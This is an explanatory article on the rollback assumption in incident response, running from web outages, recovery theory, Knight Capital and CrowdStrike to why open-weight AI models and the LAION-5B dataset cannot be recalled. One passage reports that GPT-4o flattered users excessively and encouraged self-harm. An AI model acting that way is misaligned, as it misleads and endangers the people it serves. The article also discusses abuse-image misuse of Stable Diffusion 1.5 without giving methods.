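# The rollback assumption in incident response and AI deployments that cannot be recalled

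## What is the rollback assumption?

Incident response is the work of detecting a failure in a running computer service, limiting the damage, restoring the service and finding the cause. Teams that run online services tend to return to the last version or setting that worked, which engineers call a rollback, before they look for the cause. This order rests on the rollback assumption, the seldom-stated belief that going back is possible and will end the trouble. The assumption usually holds for a website. AI developers cannot rely on it as much, because strangers may hold copies of a faulty model and people may already have acted on its output.

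### An ordinary outage

Cloudflare runs a network that carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites. On 5 December 2025, its engineers were gradually rolling out a protection against a newly disclosed security flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. An internal testing program did not work with the new setting. Nobody needed the program at the time, so the engineers switched it off through a configuration system that updates every server within seconds.

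According to Cloudflare (2025), the change went live at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network by 08:48. Many websites began returning error pages, and the affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare serves. Automated alerts fired at 08:50, and the team declared an incident. Engineers reverted the change at 09:11. By 09:12 the reversal had reached every server and all traffic was back to normal.

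The company published its diagnosis the same day. Switching off the testing program had made the servers skip a rule. A later line of code still tried to read that rule's result, and failed when there was none. The error had been in the code for years, but the company could end the outage without fixing it, as long as it knew which change to undo.

Such a document is called a postmortem, which Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines as a written record of an incident, its impact, the steps taken to mitigate it, its root causes and the follow-up work meant to prevent a recurrence. Cloudflare's follow-up list included giving configuration changes the same staged checks as new software. Two weeks later, Cloudflare (2025) set out a wider plan, "Code Orange: Fail Small", with priority over all other work.

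The bad change at Cloudflare was a configuration setting rather than the textbook case of a new software release, but the sequence was the usual one. AI companies follow the same sequence. When a routing change overloaded part of ChatGPT's capacity on 14 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) reverted it at 5:18 p.m. Pacific time, and service recovered about a minute later, some 40 minutes after the trouble began.

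### Mitigating before understanding

*Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020), an essay that O'Reilly published in collaboration with Google, explains why teams work in this order. It defines a mitigation as any action that reduces the impact of a breakage. A generic mitigation helps with a wide variety of outages, and its most important property is that responders can use it before they fully understand what is wrong. Rollback is probably the most common. Others include moving traffic away from a broken site ("draining" it), adding capacity, blocking a user or query that causes crashes, and running the service in a reduced mode.

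Mace proposes judging a team by its "time to mitigate" rather than its "time to fix", because users suffer until something stops the damage. If a team has only fixes that are specific to one problem, users wait through the whole diagnosis. Mace argues that building a broad tool in advance is easier than speeding up diagnosis, because a team that could easily find its problems would mostly not have caused them.

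Google's *Incident Response*, a chapter of its guidance on site reliability engineering (keeping large online services running), describes an outage in which responders had no rollback tool. European customers of Google Kubernetes Engine, a service that runs customers' software on clusters of machines, could not create new clusters for 6 hours and 40 minutes. Responders had found a plausible cause, a corrupt software image, by 9:56 a.m., but they had to work out a remedy for that particular fault, and errors did not fall to zero until 12:11 p.m. According to Google's review, rolling back all images to a known good state would have ended the harm by 10 a.m. In the chapter, Google advises responders to assess the impact, mitigate it, and then analyse the root cause, leaving the lasting fix and the postmortem until the incident is over.

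The alternative to rolling back is a forward fix, a new change that repairs the fault on top of the bad release. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, advises against it for most bugs that users can see. Engineers make mistakes when they write a patch with a manager standing over them, and a hurried patch takes the service further from any tested state. Hilton reports that Google has often seen such patches fail or make things worse. At Google, the releasing team "rolls back first and investigates the problem second".

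Responders can postpone the full explanation, but before they act they need at least a good guess about where the trouble lies. Mace gives the example of an engineer who drains traffic from a server with a bad release, only to see the same errors 30 minutes later when the next server installs it. *Adventures in SRE-land* (Newson, 2017) describes an incident in which nobody pressed the "undo" button until the team had traced the fault to one change in a release that was still rolling out.

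They also need a rollback that works. Mace warns that far too many "think they have safe rollbacks" and find out during an outage that they do not. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a company drill in which engineers blocked access to a single test database. Many services that depended on it failed within minutes, and the attempt to undo the block failed because nobody had tried the procedure beforehand. Restoring access by another route took up to an hour.

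Automation can also undo a rollback. On 25 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) restored ChatGPT and its other services by about 2:50 a.m. by rolling back an incompatible configuration. A bug in the deployment system stopped the team's block on that configuration from working. Automation then reinstalled it, and a second disruption followed from about 4:24 to 4:58 a.m. After another outage in August, OpenAI (2026) listed safer, more gradual rollbacks among its improvements. Hilton advises teams that have not rolled back for a few weeks to do so "just because", as practice, while the current release is healthy.

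### The four conditions

For Hilton, rollbacks work on the "implicit assumption" that they are easy to perform and that people can trust them to be low-risk. Both points concern the act of going back. Whether going back settles the matter depends on more than that, and the full assumption comes to four conditions:

1. The operator controls every running copy.
2. A good earlier state exists.
3. Returning to that state stops the harm.
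4. The harm done in the meantime is tolerable, or somebody can repair it.

Web services are easy for their operators to control. Cloudflare's reversal reached its whole network in about a minute because Cloudflare owned the servers. The *Preface* to Google's 2016 handbook on site reliability engineering gives this ease of control as one reason the discipline developed around the web, where changing server-side software is "comparatively contained".

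Engineers partly create a good earlier state in advance. Suppose a new release needs an extra column in a database. If the team adds the column and later goes back to the old program, that program will run against a database that nobody has tested it with. Hilton recommends an intermediate release, identical to the old one except that it can handle the new database layout. The team installs that first, then changes the database, and only then ships the new feature. If either new release has a problem, the team can return to a version that can read the data.

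Rolling back stops the harm only if a recent change caused it, which is usually the case. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017, found that new software releases made up 37% of outage triggers and configuration changes 31%. The remaining third or so includes triggers such as hardware faults and shifts in user behaviour, for which there may be no change to roll back. Responders can also suspect a release that isn't at fault. On 6 August 2026, during an incident that lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes, GitHub (2026), which hosts software projects, rolled back a deployment and so confirmed that its contents were not the cause. Replacing the running processes had briefly cut capacity at one site and strained the others.

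The condition about tolerable harm gets the least discussion in this literature, probably because web engineers could long take it for granted. Someone who gets an error page can usually try again later. In its advice on emergencies, Google tells responders that "typically, no one is in physical danger", and a footnote to the 2016 preface excludes software for nuclear plants, aircraft and medical equipment. O'Reilly's *Example Postmortem*, a teaching example about a Shakespeare search engine that is down for 66 minutes, records the damage as 1.21 billion lost queries and no lost revenue.

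Google's reliability leaders have since qualified this. The USENIX article *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) says that error budgets, which are agreed allowances for how much a service may fail, suited products that were largely stateless, meaning they kept little data between requests. Google's products now have some losses that must never occur, such as privacy breaches and data loss, and mitigating these quickly is not enough. The condition can therefore fail even without AI.

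### How the assumption shapes an investigation

Diagnosis can wait when the four conditions hold. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* describes the urge to hunt for the root cause at the start of a major outage and tells engineers, "Ignore that instinct!" They should first get the system working as well as it can, while saving logs and other evidence for later. The delay does little harm because, after a successful rollback, users no longer encounter the fault and engineers can still study the bad version. However, according to the chapter, freezing the system may be better than letting it run if a bug may be corrupting data beyond recovery.

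Waiting goes wrong when a team mistakes mitigation for a fix. In May 2017 an engineer at Google noticed that a new release for the Google Home speaker was fetching voice-recognition files far too often, and stopped the rollout at 25% of users. Colleagues blamed a bug they already knew about, raised the limit on requests and resumed the rollout. Customers began to report errors on 31 May. The team raised the limit again, the complaints stopped, and the rollout continued to every device. Over the weekend of 3 June, half of users' requests failed. According to Google, mitigation stopped the impact three times, but the problem kept returning until someone found the cause. Google concluded that the team should have paused the rollout after the first mitigation until it understood the problem. Pausing a rollout gives a team time to investigate, but only an operator who controls distribution can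 do it.

The incident formally ends when service returns. Newson declared it "closed" once the rollback was complete, and Google's incident tool then created a blank postmortem, which eventually listed nine follow-up tasks. *Incident Management Guide*, a primer on Google's process by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, also places the write-up after the incident is resolved. Responders keep users informed throughout, but the process has no separate step for finding people the fault has already harmed and remedying that harm, and an outage hardly needs one.

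For the same reason, postmortems mostly examine the operator's own systems and ways of working. Google Cloud's *Conduct thorough postmortems* advises focusing on processes, tools and technologies. The leading root-cause categories in Google's figures are software (41%), failures in the development process (20%) and complex system behaviours (17%), with deployment planning and network failures well behind. All of these are internal to the operator, or nearly so. Falzone and Treynor Sloss think this focus is too narrow even for Google, where engineers tend to explain an outage as a chain of failures and so look for the component that broke rather than at wider factors. Postmortems do record impact, and Google's reviewers check that the record is complete. In the Shakespeare example, though, the impact is recorded as a number of queries, and nobody has to find the people who sent them.

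### Where AI systems break the conditions

Training an AI model produces its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. A hosted model stays on the provider's servers, and users reach it over a network, as they do with ChatGPT. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify.

Rollback requires control over the running copies, which a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. A developer who discovers a flaw can withdraw the file or post a better one, but copies already downloaded keep running, and only the people who hold them can replace them. A good earlier version may well exist, but the developer can't make anyone return to it. The developer can only publish a corrected new version and try to persuade people to adopt it.

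A derivative is a model made from another model, for example by training it further, compressing it, merging it with another, or teaching a new model to imitate its outputs. The original developer has even less control over a derivative, since they may not know it exists. If the flaw was in the parent model from the start, the derivative also has no good earlier state to return to, and its maker may have to rebuild it from a repaired parent.

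Outputs that people have acted on pose a different problem, which arises even with a hosted model, where the provider controls every copy and has a sound version to restore. Restoring that version prevents new bad answers but doesn't stop the harm from earlier ones. If a bank has already refused a loan on the model's advice, or a programmer has already built faulty code from the model into a product, the damage continues until somebody finds and corrects the mistake.

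An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, sending messages or changing databases. Reverting an agent to an earlier version does not undo its past actions, so here too reverting does not stop all the harm. It is also doubtful that the interim harm will be tolerable or repairable, as the assumption requires. An operator with a backup may be able to restore a deleted table, but nobody can unsend a message that its recipient has read. In recovery theory, such effects belong to the "outside world", which does not return to an earlier state along with the system. Sometimes a refund or a correction notice can offset what the agent did. Measured by time to mitigate, the incident could count as over when the operator reverts the agent, even if the agent's payments still stand and its messages are still in people's inboxes. Investigators therefore need other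 measures of success.

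## What can a rollback not undo in ordinary computing?

Computer scientists who studied crash recovery described the limits of rollback long before anyone deployed an AI model. They used printers and cash machines as examples, and their terms also apply to AI.

### Output that has left the system

*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, reviews methods for recovering programs that run as several processes on a network. During normal operation, each process periodically saves a copy of its state, called a checkpoint, in storage that survives a crash. After a crash, the process restarts from a checkpoint and loses only the work it has done since. Cloudflare's engineers restored an earlier setting, whereas this kind of rollback leaves the program unchanged and returns it to an earlier point in its run.

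Rollback is harder when processes exchange messages. Suppose process A sends a message to process B, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint saved before it sent the message. B has received a message that A's restored state has no record of sending. To be consistent with A, B must also roll back, and so must any process that has since received a message from B. In the worst case, every process ends up back at the start, which is known as the domino effect. Designers can prevent it by making the processes coordinate their checkpoints.

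A rollback cannot undo a computer's effects on the outside world, such as a character a printer has printed or money a cash machine has paid out. Suppose a cash machine pays out £100 and the bank's computer crashes before it has saved the debit. When the computer restarts from its last checkpoint, the account still shows the £100, and the customer can withdraw it again.

This is the output commit problem. To handle it, a system must make sure, before it sends output to the outside world, that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. The bank's computer should therefore save the debit before it releases the money. If it crashes between the two steps, it finds the saved debit when it restarts and can still pay. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, adds that such postponed actions should carry a number, so that a restarted system can recognise and discard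 duplicates.

Input needs similar care, because a customer may not type the same request again after a crash. A common solution is to save each incoming message before the program processes it. Elnozahy and colleagues measure the overhead of all this saving by how much it delays output and slows the system overall.

The rule protects against crashes but does not make the output correct. The survey covers only failures in which a process stops and loses its working memory, and explicitly excludes processes that keep running but behave wrongly. If a fault in the bank's program makes it pay out £1,000 instead of £100, a system that follows the rule will still save the state that led to the mistake.

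Saving state can even preserve the fault itself. In *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*, Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000) showed that to recover without the programmer's help, a program must save enough work that its user cannot tell it has failed. It must also lose enough work to return to a point before the fault damaged its data, or it will fail again in the same way. If a text editor corrupts its own memory, saves its state before displaying the next character, and then crashes, the saved copy contains the corruption. The researchers found that the two requirements conflicted for more than 90% of faults in applications and for 3–15% of faults in the operating system. They also assumed that a faulty program would crash before it produced wrong output, which is generous even for ordinary software, and a language model that gives bad advice usually keeps running.

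### Rewind, repair, replay

Brown and Patterson's *Undo for Operators* (2003) addresses faults that leave a system running but doing the wrong thing, especially operator mistakes. Brown and Patterson cite estimates that operator error causes roughly 20% to 50% of outages. In one of their examples, an operator misconfigures a spam filter, and the mail server loses messages until somebody finds the problem. The operator could restore a backup, but would lose all the mail that had arrived since the backup was made.

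Their alternative has three steps. In the rewind step, the operator restores everything on the server, from the operating system to the mailboxes, to its state at a point before the mistake. In the repair step, the operator corrects the filter or makes any other change. In the replay step, the system repeats all the user actions and mail deliveries since that point, this time on the repaired server.

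To make the replay possible, a program between the users and the server records each request. It records what the user wanted, such as deleting a particular message, rather than which bytes on the disk changed, so the request can still be replayed if the operator has replaced the mail software. Brown and Patterson built a working version for e-mail with 13 kinds of recorded request, and found that one disk could hold days or weeks of the log.

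A rollback cannot undo what people have already seen. Suppose a user reads a message carrying a virus and replies to it. The operator then rewinds the server, installs a virus filter and replays the day's activity. The filter discards the message, so the user finds a reply in the mailbox but not the message it answered. The mailbox is now correct, but it looks broken to the user. This mismatch between the repaired past and what someone outside the system remembers is called external inconsistency.

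Brown and Patterson point out that most differences after a repair are welcome because the repair was meant to produce them. Only differences in something a person has already seen need attention. Their system finds these by storing a short fingerprint of what it showed each user and comparing it with what the replay produces.

Finding an inconsistency does not remove it, and no complete cure exists. An operator can respond in four ways.

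A system can tolerate some inconsistencies after a rollback. The e-mail system ignores changes in message order, because mail often arrives out of order and the user's mail program usually sorts it. It also tolerates messages that appear only after the repair. A system can't tolerate a change once somebody has relied on the detail that changed. A shop can let its stock estimate shift by a few items, but not if it has already promised the last one to a customer.

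**Compensate or explain.** When a message disappears or changes during a replay, the system leaves a note in the user's mailbox that apologizes and gives the reason. If a user had filed a message in a folder that no longer exists, the system creates a substitute folder under "Lost&Found". The case is harder when a user deleted a message because of its content and the repair has since altered that content. The user might now want to keep the message, so the system cancels the deletion, tells the user and lets them decide. An explanation helps only if it reaches the right person while they can still act on it. If the original message was a forged invoice and the user has already paid it, a note about its removal does not recover the money.

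If the recipient is another computer, its operator may be able to roll it back too, so that the two systems agree again. The operator must have an undo facility and be willing to use it. The second computer may also have passed the data on to a third, so more systems must be rolled back, as in the domino effect, and any people the data has reached cannot be. Even finding out how far the data has spread can take substantial resources. Gray describes an early proposal by Davies and Bjork for a database that would record which transactions had depended on which data, so that a correction could follow the same path. Graham Wood at the University of Newcastle showed that this record grows exponentially.

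**One approach is to delay the outgoing action.** When a mail server cannot deliver a message, it normally sends the author a failure notice, or bounce. Brown and Patterson hold back the final bounce, typically for four hours, and meanwhile tell the sender that the server will keep trying. If the operator corrects the fault in that time, the replay delivers the mail and the sender needs no further notice. Once the final bounce has gone out, the replay must not deliver the message, because the sender may already have reacted by telephoning or by writing to somebody else. Delay does not work for urgent actions, since a cash machine, for example, cannot keep a customer waiting four hours. It also fails when the operator discovers the fault after the delay has ended. Four hours is reasonable when an operator notices bouncing mail, but it is far too short for an error that surfaces at the end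 of the month.

### Compensating transactions and sagas

Database designers had worked on compensation well before this e-mail system. A database transaction is a group of changes that takes effect either completely or not at all, such as the debit and credit in a bank transfer. Until a transaction completes, or "commits", the database can abandon it and erase its effects. After that, only another transaction can alter them.

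Gray distinguishes actions by whether a system needs to reverse them and whether it can. Writing to a scratch file needs no reversal, because nobody depends on the file. The system can and must reverse an ordinary database update if the transaction fails. Gray calls an action "real" if nobody can undo it, such as operating a cash dispenser or an aeroplane's wings. A system should put off real actions until the transaction commits. In a later interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, Gray added drilling a hole in a piece of metal and firing a missile as examples.

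When a completed transaction turns out to be wrong, the remedy is what Gray calls a compensating transaction. If an employer has underpaid somebody, it makes another payment for the difference. Accountants have long corrected their books this way, marking the error and adding a new entry rather than altering the original.

Gray's example of a harder case is a travel agent who books a customer's flight with an airline, car with a rental company and room with a hotel. The customer sees the trip as one transaction, but each company treats its own booking as a complete transaction, which the agent has no power to erase. If the customer calls off the trip, the agent has to cancel the bookings one by one. Gray proposes that each completed step should leave a log entry that identifies the transaction that would reverse it and includes the details that transaction needs. If all else fails, the reversing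 transaction might send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, named this kind of arrangement a saga, and engineers still use the term. They wanted to stop long transactions from holding on to parts of a database and delaying shorter ones. A saga splits a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, and the database can run other people's transactions in between. The database guarantees that either all the steps succeed or compensating transactions make up for those already completed. If the travel agent's system books the flight and the car and then finds no hotel room, it cancels the car and then the flight, since compensation usually runs in reverse order. Some software for AI agents now works on the same principle.

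The drawback of this split is that others can see and act on the early steps before the whole is complete. While the agent held the last seat on the flight, the airline may have turned away another traveller, who took the train. Cancelling the booking frees the seat but does not help that traveller.

Colombo and Pace distinguish compensation from rollback in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*. A perfect rollback leaves no evidence of the original action or its reversal, while compensation leaves evidence of both. If a bank returns a mistaken transfer, even without charging a fee, the account history still shows both payments. This evidence helps anyone who later has to work out what happened.

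Colombo and Pace also show that the available remedy depends on timing. An online bookshop can roll back an order as long as only its own computers are involved. Once it has placed an order with a shipping agent, it has to check whether there is still time to cancel. If there is, the shop may charge the customer a fee, and if there isn't, it can only send an apology. A compensating step can also fail, and then a human operator has to take over. For compensation to work, somebody has to decide in advance what would make up for each action, and the system has to keep track of which actions it has taken.

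### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its order system went wrong for about 45 minutes and cost the company more than $460 million. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight was installing new software on eight servers that sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. On incoming orders, the new software reused a marker that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005, Knight's engineers had moved the step that signaled to Power Peg when an order was filled, without retesting the function.

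The marker started the new function on the seven updated servers, as Knight intended, but on the eighth it started Power Peg. Power Peg kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough. The system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

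Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to stop the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. This rollback made matters worse. Power Peg was still on those servers and orders were still arriving with the marker, so all eight servers could now fail in the same way. The old software had been safe only as long as nobody sent it orders of the new type. In terms of the four conditions, the earlier state Knight restored was no longer good.

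The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting the system would have stopped the orders whatever their cause, even if the old software was also faulty.

Stopping the orders still left Knight with the trades. It had built up about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned in 74 others. An exchange can cancel mistaken trades, but City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reports that the New York Stock Exchange identified irregular trading in 140 stocks and cancelled trades in only six. Daily Maverick reported that the cancellations covered trades at prices at least 30% above or below the opening price. Most of Knight's trades therefore appear to have stood. The people on the other side of a trade need to know whether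 they can rely on it, and Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, defended the use of fixed rules for such decisions because they gave the market certainty (quoted by the law firm CMS, 2012).

Knight had to compensate instead, by selling what it had bought by mistake and buying back what it had sold. The next day it announced, in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Provides Update Regarding August 1st Disruption To Routing* (2012), that it had got rid of the entire position, at a loss initially put at about $440 million, and that the erroneous orders had not harmed its clients. But other investors were affected. The SEC found that in 37 stocks the price had moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some investors got better prices than they otherwise would have, and others got worse ones. Knight's later trades closed its own position but could not give those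 investors the prices they had missed.

### CrowdStrike, 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and receives frequent small updates about new methods of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that on 19 July 2024 the company released a faulty update for Windows at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. The withdrawal stopped the faulty file from spreading, as a rollback at the source should, and computers that came online later were unaffected.

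The rollback did much less for the computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the update and the program that read it. The update required the program to check a 21st value, but the program had only 20, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing one. Earlier updates and tests had accepted anything in the 21st place, so the program had never tried to read it.

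The software includes a driver that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early during start-up to catch malicious programs that also start early. A computer with the bad file could therefore crash at each restart before fetching the corrected version. In many cases a technician had to start the machine in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024) puts the number of affected machines at over 8.5 million. By 29 July, ten days after the release, CrowdStrike counted about 99% of its Windows installations as back online. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) acknowledges the round-the-clock work of the company's customers and partners.

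CrowdStrike had a good earlier version and could distribute it worldwide, but could not install it on a computer that would not start. Cloudflare's servers, by contrast, could still receive the old setting. CrowdStrike's customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind on the main security program, but not on the small updates. CrowdStrike has since given them more control over these updates and now releases them in stages. Staging limits how many computers crash before somebody notices, though a crashed computer is still just as hard to repair.

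### Restoring a system and restoring the world

Gray compares the record that makes an undo possible to the string Theseus unrolled as he entered the Labyrinth and followed back out after killing the Minotaur. The string let Theseus undo his journey in but not the killing, because the Minotaur "was not a protected object".

An operator who restores a system can check the result against a saved state, but there is no saved state for what the system has changed in the outside world. To undo as much of that as possible, somebody has to find out what the system sent, who received it and what they have done with it since. The remedies then depend largely on others, such as a stock exchange that agrees to cancel a trade, a shipping agent who can still stop a parcel, or a technician with access to the crashed machine.

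## What can be done about a flaw in published model weights?

A developer who finds a flaw in published weights usually doesn't know who holds copies, and some holders may prefer the flawed version. CrowdStrike's customers, by contrast, wanted their computers repaired and worked round the clock to do it.

### Five corrections for hosted models

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early response plan for dangerous AI models, adapts incident response from computer security to the most capable models of the time, such as GPT-4. It lists five kinds of correction that a developer can make after release. The plan covers only models whose developer, or some other party upstream, still controls access, which excludes models with published weights. It describes the restrictions on openly released models such as BLOOM and Llama 2 as "largely unenforceable".

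Some part of each correction does survive publication, though usually a small one:

| Correction | On a hosted model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Block certain users, or admit only approved ones | A hosting site can screen new downloaders, but not people who already have the file |
| Frequency limits | Cap requests, users or applications | Nothing on a user's own machine, apart from the cost of hardware |
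| Capability or feature limits | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can take in, retrain it to drop a skill | The developer can publish a changed version, but holders can keep the old one and run it without any separate filter |
| Use restrictions | Ban high-stakes uses and penalise customers who ignore the ban | Licence terms still apply, but the developer cannot see most violations |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market or destroy it | The developer can remove its own download, but other copies keep running |

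Licence terms are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence explicitly forbade it.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. After an April update, outsiders found that the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could not have reverted the downloaded copies.

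Correcting flaws is not fully solved even for hosted models. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists it as an unsolved technical problem, along with building models that resist harmful modification.

### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

One well-documented withdrawal began with LAION-5B, a dataset from LAION, a German non-profit that publishes data and tools for machine-learning research. The dataset was a list of more than 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, each with a piece of text. It did not include the images, so anyone training a model on it had to download them from the linked sites. Developers used parts of LAION-5B to train Stable Diffusion, a popular series of open-weight image generators.

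Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the dataset for images of child sexual abuse, mainly using hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes for known abuse images, so a researcher can find a match without looking at the picture. An ordinary hash matches only an identical file, but a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, still matches after small changes to the image. Thiel also looked for images similar to the known ones and used automatic classifiers, and outside parties verified the new candidates. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers viewed no abuse content themselves. They reported the links to the US clearing house for such material, and a Canadian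 child-protection centre confirmed matches where it could.

LAION heard of the findings from the press on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report, and took the dataset down that day. LAION (2023) described the removal as temporary and precautionary. It later complained that Stanford had known of the findings for weeks or months.

Removing the list could not delete the images people had already downloaded with it. In a 404 Media article reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Thiel said that anyone with the full dataset "absolutely" had abuse images too, unless they had taken extraordinary steps to avoid it. LAION deleted the copies it could reach and urged everyone else to delete or clean theirs. Some copies stayed online. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the child-safety non-profit Thorn, describes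 one that was still available on Hugging Face. Thorn notified the company, which contacted the uploader and eventually disabled access.

LAION reissued the dataset as Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024. It obtained about 16 million hashes from two child-protection organisations, and more from Thiel, and compared them with hashes of the dataset's images that it had already computed in 2023 (LAION, 2024). It removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported as live. LAION thinks most of the others were already dead, but it didn't open any of the links to check. It also removed entries that its filters marked as suspicious, about 65 million in one version and 176 million in a stricter one.

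Those extra removals helped LAION solve a problem with any public warning of this kind. A list of the 2,236 bad links would have helped holders of the old dataset clean it, but it would also have been a directory of abuse images. Holders could instead compare their copy with the new version and delete whatever was missing from the new one. The comparison did not reveal the bad links because they were hidden among tens of millions of harmless ones. The repair covered only images that the organisations knew of by July 2024, and it depended on holders choosing to carry it out.

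### The models trained on the dataset

Cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), the Stanford report recommended that image generators trained on LAION-5B "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible".

It was uncertain how much the abuse images had affected the models. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, the Stanford report says that the images probably had some influence, and that repeated copies of one image could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim. It also says that the images did not necessarily change a model's output drastically, because a model can produce such material by combining what it has learned about sex and about children. For this reason, Thorn does not consider it enough to remove abuse images from training data, and also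 advises developers not to train one model on both adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children.

The most important model was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the company Runway released in October 2022. By June 2023, Thorn and Stanford had found that offenders were using it to make abuse images. The model stayed on its official Hugging Face page until the end of August 2024, more than eight months after Stanford's recommendation. It was downloaded over 6 million times in the preceding month, more than any other image generator on the site, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), an essay by two AI safety specialists who had been questioning the companies involved.

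Hugging Face told the essayists that it had not removed the model. Runway had removed it, and told ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* that this was a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. That explanation gave people who already had the file no reason to delete it.

Thorn found no similar removal at other sites that carried the model, such as GitHub and Civitai. Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, also had hundreds of derivatives. A Civitai spokesperson told IEEE Spectrum that the company did not know what data the model had been trained on and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse. Copies also returned to Hugging Face. One uploader's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* calls the copy a mirror of the "now deprecated" original and disclaims any link with Runway.

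### Measures that remain after publication

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, accepts in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that a published model "cannot be rolled back", but adds that stopping downloads can slow its spread.

Removing the official download affects people who have not yet downloaded the model and programs that download it again from the official address. It does not affect anyone who has a saved copy or is willing to look for a mirror, so it works best soon after release. Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 after it had been available for 22 months.

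Hosting sites can take down copies that other people have uploaded, as Hugging Face did with the leftover dataset, but each site decides for itself. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people after pressure from payment processors, and that users then moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Unless the large sites act together, a request to one of them may mostly move the files elsewhere. Sites also need to know who is entitled to request a takedown. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing behind Stable Diffusion 1.5, asked Hugging Face to take the model down as leaked intellectual property. According to Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)*, the site flagged the model as disputed, then closed the matter when Stability AI withdrew the request.

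Inference providers, companies that run models on their own machines for paying customers, can stop offering a model as quickly as a developer can stop a hosted one. This cuts off customers who have no suitable hardware. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that cloud companies, which rent out the machines, could also detect harmful uses, identify the customer responsible and enforce a shutdown. Neither kind of company can stop people from running the model at home. Replicate, a provider that has offered Stable Diffusion 1.5, tells customers on the model's page that they can also run it on their own computers. Providers probably have more influence over the use of the largest language models, because few people own machines that can run them. A provider in another country may still refuse to cooperate.

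A few large companies might be able to carry out a partial recall together, since the available figures suggest that much of the traffic passes through them. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generating models on Hugging Face in 2025, and the download figures for gpt-oss-120b and Stable Diffusion 1.5 come from that site. O'Brien and colleagues state that most AI deployments, especially large ones, run on cloud companies' machines, though they give no percentage. But download counts don't show how many copies are in use or where, and one program may download the same file many times. Neither Thorn nor IEEE Spectrum measured whether use of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell after the removal.

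The worst misuse may be the hardest for these companies to stop. Thorn found that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular way to make AI abuse images in dark-web communities. Thorn circulated a draft of its study before the removal, so the finding provides little evidence about the removal's effect. But members of such communities are unlikely to delete a model just because its developer has stopped offering it.

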